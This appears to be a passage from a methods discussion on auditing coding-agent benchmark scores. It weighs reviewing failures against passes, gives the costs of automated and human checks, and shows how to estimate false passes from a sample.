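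There are still good reasons to start with failures. An agent that scores 95% on 500 tasks has 25 failures to read, compared with 475 passes, and the failed patches often reveal a mismatch. Someone who only wants to know why an agent failed doesn't need to examine its passes. In a safety assessment, underestimating the agent is the greater worry, so it makes sense to correct false failures first. The corrected score is then best reported as an upper estimate.

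Checking passes automatically is fairly cheap. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task generating tests, or about $800 for 500 tasks, plus 300 hours on rented servers. The human work that follows costs more. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task. At that rate, reading all 400 passes of an agent that scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark would take 800 hours, compared with 200 hours for its 100 failures.

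A random sample of passes would be enough to correct the total. Reading 50 of the 400 passes would take about 100 hours. If five were wrong, the share of false passes would be around 10%, with a plausible range of 3% to 22%. The score should then fall by between 3 and 17 percentage points before any correction for false failures. This wide range also assumes that reviewers can reach a verdict on every pass. Wang and colleagues could not reach one for two thirds of the patches they inspected, so reviewers should also report how many passes they left undecided.
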